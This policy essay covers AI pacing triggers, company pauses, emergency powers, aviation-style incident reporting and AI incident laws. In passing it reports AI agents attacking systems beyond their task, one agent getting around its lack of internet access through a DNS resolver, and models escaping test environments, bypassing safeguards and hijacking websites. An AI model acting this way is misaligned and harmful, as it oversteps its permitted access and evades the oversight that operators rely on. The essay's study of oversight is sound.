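AI companies have written triggers for themselves as if-then commitments. The company promises to apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated capability level, or to stop work until it can apply them. Anthropic published its first set in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December.

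Anthropic's version included a promise to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause even if other developers did not, as *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) recounts. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023. A promise to stop is easy to make when the threshold is years away, and by 2026 it was much closer.

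OpenAI's trigger did lead to action. On 6 August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and allowed the rest to continue.

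On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The company had some evidence from a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which used decoy targets to find out whether a model would attack surrounding systems when its assigned task was very hard. Without the usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

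OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that it had passed, all within 26 days. Its judgements may all have been correct, but a bank would not be allowed to certify its own recovery this way.

### Which pauses followed a rule

OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer was separate from the Astra slowdown, although the company described both in the same announcement. Fortune (2026) points out that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level, and quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Kahn says the two-week pause began in late July, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced that pause, so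 it was a fresh decision rather than one the framework had required.

Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that smaller training exercises continued while OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements for it.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find one another. OpenAI stopped training again. Kahn reports that the company would restart once it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more adversarial testing. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI must be "confident" in its additional safeguards. An outsider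 could check whether a network gap had closed more easily than whether the company was confident. OpenAI also said that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

A few days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI evidently had a standard, but without a published threshold, outsiders couldn't tell how much judgement went into applying it.

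In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, it had temporarily changed its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

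In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had recently raised the standard for its next generation of models and found that it didn't yet meet the new one.

| Action in 2026 | Written rule or fresh decision? |
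|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, from late July | Fresh decision after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, August | Written rule, which OpenAI applied to itself |
| Anthropic's temporary changes of pace, by early September | Fresh decision |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Fresh decision, with a condition for restarting |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Judgement against a company standard |
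| Anthropic's training delay, November | Fresh decision to adopt and apply a higher standard |

Only the Astra slowdown clearly followed a trigger that the company had published well in advance. The other decisions show that companies can stop without one, at least while an incident is recent or the public is watching. They are weak evidence about what the same companies would do in a quiet year with a competitor about to overtake them.

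The models that attacked Hugging Face had not set off OpenAI's trigger either. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical. The cybersecurity threshold is based on a model's capabilities, while the problem in July was how the agents used theirs. A second trigger, based on incidents, would cover this. For example, any unauthorised access to an outside system could halt the training involved until an independent reviewer had established the cause.

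### How much time a delay buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It is small mainly because the company's research continues during the delay.

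Both claims could be true, since six weeks is a large sacrifice for one company but a small change for the whole industry. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

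Anthropic has also adopted a written rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei would like a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The waiting period starts automatically, so nobody has to decide whether the situation is alarming enough to justify one.

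Lifland reports that a 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the corresponding delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. In both cases, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

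Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. The offer would certainly do little to slow AI development, but Lifland sees some value in it as practice, since a company that has already managed a short wait may find a longer one easier to accept.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes measuring computing power instead. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computers, and an independent auditor would check the figures. A cap would then limit the share used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by about a year. The cap would have a much bigger effect than a waiting period, but it would also demand much more of companies. In their example,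 one company starts out using 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable.

### Thresholds that stop working

A fixed computing threshold can go out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later. By then California's law would no longer cover an equally capable model, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover one for only about three more months.

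Thresholds based on test scores have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then worried that some of the problems might have appeared in the model's training data, so it had to build a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

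People also game whatever a trigger measures. A bank can delay reporting bad loans, and a company under a computing cap could relabel research as customer service. Larsen and Dean try to prevent one version of this by requiring companies to disclose how much of their customer traffic they later train on. Auditors would help, but they would have to understand research that companies prefer to keep secret.

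Finally, people can rewrite a threshold when it starts to constrain them, as regulators did for savings and loans and Anthropic did with its promise to pause. In August, OpenAI said it planned to revise its framework, less than two weeks after invoking it. A revision doesn't necessarily weaken a framework, and one first written in 2023 probably needed updating. But it is dangerous for the company bound by the framework to choose both when to revise it and what to change. It would be safer to set the dates and procedure for revisions beforehand, and to have someone else approve any weakening.

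### Tightening on a timetable

The ozone treaty is the best-known example of a rule designed to be revised. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted controls for years. In March 1985 governments agreed on a framework convention that contained no binding cuts, and two months later British scientists announced that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply.

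The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% and eventually by 50%. Those cuts would not have been enough to save the ozone layer, but the treaty also required governments to reassess the controls at least every four years in light of new science. A two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the change would bind every member without a new ratification.

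Governments used this procedure quickly. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996. Trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside the treaty, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. The world has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

Members of the Montreal Protocol didn't need a new ozone crisis to make them revisit the rules, because reviews were scheduled in advance. They could also check compliance without relying on countries' own reports. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

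AI lacks some of these advantages. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had begun to develop profitable substitutes. Air sampling can detect CFC emissions but not an unauthorised training run. Countries could still copy the timetable by agreeing on light reporting duties first and setting dates for expert reviews that can tighten them.

### Treaties drafted before they are needed

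Chatham House, a London research institute, proposes that governments draft agreements on AI crises now and keep them ready. Its precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States and its neighbours had been proposing such limits for years before enough countries would accept them, so governments already had proposals to work from when they adopted the amendment.

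Such a draft should settle the main obligations, the wording and how to handle violations. It should come in modules, so that governments can use the parts that fit the crisis they face. A section on AI-designed biological weapons, for instance, might require countries to report a threat as soon as someone crosses an agreed "red line". Drafters should rely on existing bodies to enforce the agreement wherever possible. Chatham House suggests that governments can agree on a text before they agree to be bound by it, which makes early work easier. The most contentious questions, such as who pays, could wait.

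Some protocols wouldn't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to a market crash involving AI.

Drafting in advance removes one source of delay, but political delay remains. Chatham House accepts that using a draft in a crisis still depends on political will, and the Kigali limits were held up for about seven years. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition from AI company employees, also called for advance preparation, arguing that industry and governments might need the option to gain time and that the tools to do so did not yet exist.

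### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Chatham House wants governments to have emergency powers over AI that start automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict some AI systems. Courts would set limits, and officials would have to be open about what they did.

The American experience with emergency powers is a reason to take those limits seriously. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. A 1976 law originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote the president could not veto. The Supreme Court struck down arrangements of that kind in 1983, so Congress now needs either the president's agreement or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had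 declared to build a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

An AI emergency power could have the opposite default, ending after 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend it. Automatic expiry is risky for a permanent safety law, but it suits a temporary restriction, because officials who want to keep using an exceptional power should have to persuade the legislature. Amodei similarly wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland also supports a power to block models, but doubts anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

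Governments could still act if such powers were left unwritten. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, for example, had no AI-specific trigger and no set date for review.

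## Institutions that keep working when attention has gone

Triggers and emergency powers are useful only if somebody notices when to use them. In a quiet year, this depends on people whose job is to study small failures that hardly anyone else cares about. Aviation has more experience of this than most industries. The United States has had a near-miss reporting system for aviation for fifty years, but it has also had a collision that killed 67 people after thousands of recorded close calls.

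### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

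The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. The FAA asked NASA to run it because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else voluntarily reports something that went wrong or nearly did.
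2. An analyst with aviation expertise reads the report and removes anything that could identify the sender.
3. If the report suggests a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to correct it.
4. NASA puts the most useful reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, so people have a reason to report their own mistakes.

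NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It says the reports helped shape a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions at critical moments, and that the collision-warning system in airliners originated in them. Railways, hospitals and fire services have copied the reporting model. All of this comes from NASA's own anniversary account, in which the agency concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

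The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a smaller scheme, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 that June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations for the drop, including better weather, safer flying and people reporting less.

### Fifteen thousand close calls

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then reviewed earlier records and found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically (Michigan Public,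 2025). FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration "could have used any time".

People had reported the danger, but the FAA hadn't learned from the reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, investigators found that the FAA mostly reviewed the close calls one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule. An investigator told the board that "the pattern was missed." She also said staff feared retaliation and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad.

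A routine check might have caught the problem too. According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the FAA's rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for the Washington area. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to regularly review routes and data in its finding of probable cause. A scheduled review can begin without public alarm, but someone has to check that it took place.

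### Investigators who cannot give orders

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The board then votes on the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot impose them, but the Transportation Department must answer each recommendation formally within 90 days. NTSB staff judge whether the answer is acceptable and keep the recommendation open until they are satisfied or give up.

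Most recipients of NTSB recommendations eventually do roughly what the board asks. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports an acceptance rate of 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008. The rate barely changes between those years, so it is probably cumulative rather than annual. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%.

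That 90% makes the record look better than it is because it leaves out recommendations that are still open. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* shows that the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard satisfied the board on 36 recommendations that year. Another 197 were still open with responses the board considered unacceptable, including 60 at the FAA.

Agencies act much faster while people are watching, as the aftermath of the Washington collision shows. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the crash, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using a particular runway. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether. The board issued 50 more recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, when it finished its investigation in January 2026 (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*,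 2026). In July, Homendy wrote that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the serious gaps, though she credited Congress with progress on a bill (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

An independent investigator is valuable because it keeps asking questions after everyone else has stopped, but it usually starts only after an accident. The NTSB analysed the close calls near Reagan National only after an accident there had killed 67 people. The NTSB also has more work than it can do. Its annual report includes about twenty pages listing railway and pipeline accidents that it was legally required to investigate but for which it completed no investigation.

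### What emergency drills have shown

Drills let people practise for a disaster without waiting for one. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary emergency, while in a full-scale exercise they send out real staff and equipment. Researchers have trouble measuring the benefit of drills because major disasters are rare and there is seldom a comparable place that held no drill.

The most direct evidence comes from a terrorist attack that happened within two months of health-service exercises. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, responders recalled that the exercises had exposed some basic problems, which they fixed in time. On the night of the attack, staff could concentrate on getting blood to patients, and responders believed the fixes saved lives. However, people who took part in both the exercises and the response may be inclined to connect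 the two. The study also can't show whether an exercise would still help after five quiet years.

Countries that had held joint exercises said they responded better to the 2009 flu pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. But participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is a large part of their purpose. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and calls exercises an excellent tool, but asks for more rigorous evaluation. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, searched more than a decade of research for ways to improve exercises, rather than for evidence of whether they work.

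Drills often fail, and *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites research that attributes this to shortages of staff and money, weak coordination and rigid hierarchies. In a rigid hierarchy, a junior official may not want to point out that the director's plan has failed.

An AI drill could produce better evidence if it measured something definite. For example, officials could phone an AI company on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can shut down a model. Repeating the call every six months would show whether that time was increasing.

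### Paying for the quiet years

These institutions can do little in a quiet year without money. Pandemic grants jumped after each scare and then shrank, but the aviation reporting system, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, has operated continuously since 1976. One long-lived programme is weak evidence for a funding model. Still, the system is cheap compared with a vaccine stockpile, and pilots and airlines notice if it stops.

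A regulator can also charge the companies it oversees, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does to recover most of its budget. The fees weaken the case for cutting the budget to save taxpayers money, although Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend. Congress can cut even protected funding, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

For AI, the fee could be a fixed share of what companies spend on computing. The overseer's funding would then grow with the industry, whereas the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff did not keep up with the banking industry's growth before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The overseer's income would also depend on the industry's growth, which is a reason to have somebody else set the rate.

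### A 24-hour rule for AI incidents

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, combines reporting, investigation and the power to order changes. Ortega, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, took the parts from American rules on aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. The scheme has six steps:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the company writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks.
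2. After release, the company treats any event that weakens a claim in that case as an incident, even if it harms nobody.
3. It tells a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.
4. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is necessary.
5. The agency can then investigate the cause, with access to company documents and to the model itself.
6. It can order all relevant companies to fix the weakness, including those that had no incident.

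In Ortega's example, a company finds that an attacker has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The company had claimed its safeguards would withstand such attempts. It alerts the agency after six hours, and the agency warns the grid. The agency begins its investigation twenty days after the alert, with the emergency over. It discovers a new way around the safeguards and orders companies to test their models against it.

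The proposal defines an incident well, because the company decides much of what it will report before anything goes wrong. The definition also covers near misses, as nuclear rules already do. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

Unfortunately, a company can reduce what it has to report by claiming less. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A larger gap is that the proposal covers only publicly released systems. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so the scheme would not have covered it unless governments had extended the scheme.

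### Tracking incidents like a disease

Ortega's agency would deal with incidents one by one, as the FAA did near Reagan National. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose a way to look for patterns. They borrow from epidemiologists, who are used to deciding what to do with incomplete case counts, and sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases:

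| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody has looked |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate and controls have not reduced it |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less harm |
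| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

Each phase has its own suggested responses, from early monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits. A type of incident can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

Abraham and colleagues tested the idea on self-driving cars. California makes companies testing these cars report every collision and the miles they drive, which gives a fairly reliable record. The researchers compared this record with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they assigned phases from each source separately, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

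A government that relied on press coverage would therefore have had almost no idea which phase it was in, which is a serious problem if it aims to stay vigilant after the press has moved on. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the counts as one input, and that they need to know how much people use a technology as well as how often it fails. California's mileage rule provides the usage figure for cars, but nobody publishes a reliable equivalent for AI agents.

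### Planning without a forecast

A government that knows a type of incident is spreading still has to work out what it should be able to do about it. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain did not plan for a virus that spread through people without symptoms.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from what a government can do. Their method has three stages.

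First, they collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They do this to stop one popular fear from dominating. Of the 15 scenarios once used for American emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism.

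Next, they define each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, raters judge whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

Finally, a government chooses a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it applies, is rated at least 2 for effectiveness and is rated no more than 2 for side effects. A more cautious government could count only the worst scenarios.

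In the pilot, raters judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under most rules, so the researchers recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis now, which takes few resources.

These results are very provisional. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and did the rating itself. The method also doesn't specify when to act, so it would need triggers alongside it.

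### What the reporting laws require

The reporting duties that legislatures have adopted are narrower than Ortega's proposal, and mostly slower:

| Scheme | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in its national security case | 24 hours | Not law |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Usually 15 days | In force |
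| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |

The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California's definition excludes a loss of control that hurts nobody, so its officials could receive no reports while near misses multiply. Under Ortega's definition, they would hear about the near misses but might receive far more reports than they could read.

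The laws also differ in what happens after a report arrives. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require its maker to reduce a risk, which is close to what Ortega wants. California can seek fines but has no comparable power to examine a model and order changes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws assume somebody at the receiving end can trace an incident, contain it and repair the damage. If nobody can, the incident will go unaddressed even when the company complies fully with the law.

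### Thirty thousand reports

The number of reports could be very large. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider a problem. Among other things, the models had bypassed safeguards, escaped from test environments and hijacked websites. Some incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and others from real use. Many of the attempts failed, and most caused no known harm.

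The total number of incidents means little without the number of runs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not pass any other way, and companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, models misbehaved in 10% of runs if the total was 300,000 runs, but in only 0.1% if it was 30 million.

Suppose an agency receives 30,000 reports, of which 30 are serious. It uses an automatic filter that catches 95% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

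serious reports flagged = 0.95 × 30 = 28.5

other reports flagged = 0.01 × 29,970 = 299.7

The filter flags about 328 reports, of which only about 29, or 9%, are serious. It is still a good filter, because it removes almost 99% of all reports and misses only one or two serious ones. Serious reports are so rare here that even a small error rate on the rest produces far more false alarms than serious cases.

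The agency can keep up only if it has enough analysts. Suppose it receives 30,000 reports a quarter and its filter flags about 328 of them, including 1% of the harmless ones. If each flagged report takes an analyst two days, the agency needs about 656 days of work a quarter. An analyst works 60 days a quarter, so eleven analysts can just keep up. With ten, the backlog grows by about 28 reports a quarter. After two years, a newly flagged report would wait about nine weeks for attention, even if the company had sent it within 24 hours. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of harmless reports, the agency would need 51 analysts.

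People may also stop taking the flags seriously. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87% of the conflict alerts sent to air traffic controllers are nuisance alerts, and warning that this many could dull controllers' responses to the critical ones. In the invented agency, 91% of the flags are false. The controller in the Washington collision responded to the alert within seconds, so alert fatigue probably wasn't what went wrong that night. The NTSB recommended making alerts look or sound different depending on how severe the conflict is.

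The agency could do something similar by adding a quick human check. Suppose an analyst spends half an hour on each flagged report, keeps 95% of the serious ones and discards 90% of the others. About 57 reports would remain for full investigation, and almost half of them (27) would be serious. The work would fall to about 135 days, which three analysts can manage. The check would miss one or two more serious cases, bringing the total missed to three out of 30.

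NASA already filters aviation reports heavily. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. But an agency that discards a report as minor still needs to count it. Few of the 15,214 close calls near Reagan National would have looked serious on their own, and the danger became clear only from where they clustered. Computers can do most of the counting if companies describe their incidents in a common format.

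### Cost, secrecy and capture

Employing eleven analysts to read reports would cost $4.4 million a year, at $400,000 each including overheads, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Investigations would cost more, and companies would have to spend time writing safety cases, though Ortega limits that burden to frontier developers. Hiring may be the harder problem, since the people best able to investigate an AI model can earn far more by building one.

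A more difficult objection is that a detailed report could reveal a company's methods to its rivals or teach attackers a new technique. NASA protects its sources by removing names, which works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. An agency could keep the details private for a few months while companies fix the weakness, but publish the totals immediately. The totals should include how many reports it discarded, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether the agency is reviewing reports carefully or ignoring them.

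Penalties create a related problem, since people hide mistakes if they expect punishment. Aviation handles this by combining mandatory and confidential reporting. Airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents, while individuals can report smaller errors to NASA in confidence. AI law has so far mostly made reporting mandatory. A confidential channel for engineers would add information that their employers might prefer not to report.

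The last objection is that the industry will come to control its overseers. AI companies currently decide which incidents deserve attention, and Anthropic has commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models. An outside examiner is better than none, but one that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Government agencies can also have reasons to ignore problems. FAA managers discouraged reports of close calls because a long list reflected badly on them, not because of bribery or lobbying.

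Separating the job of investigating incidents from the job of ordering fixes helps with this. The NTSB could blame the FAA for the Washington collision because the NTSB had not designed the helicopter routes. Ortega would give one agency both powers, so after a second incident it might have to investigate its own orders. An independent investigator would avoid that conflict but would have to persuade a regulator to act, and the 197 unsatisfied recommendations suggest that this is hard. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator reject a recommendation only if it publishes its reasons before a fixed deadline.
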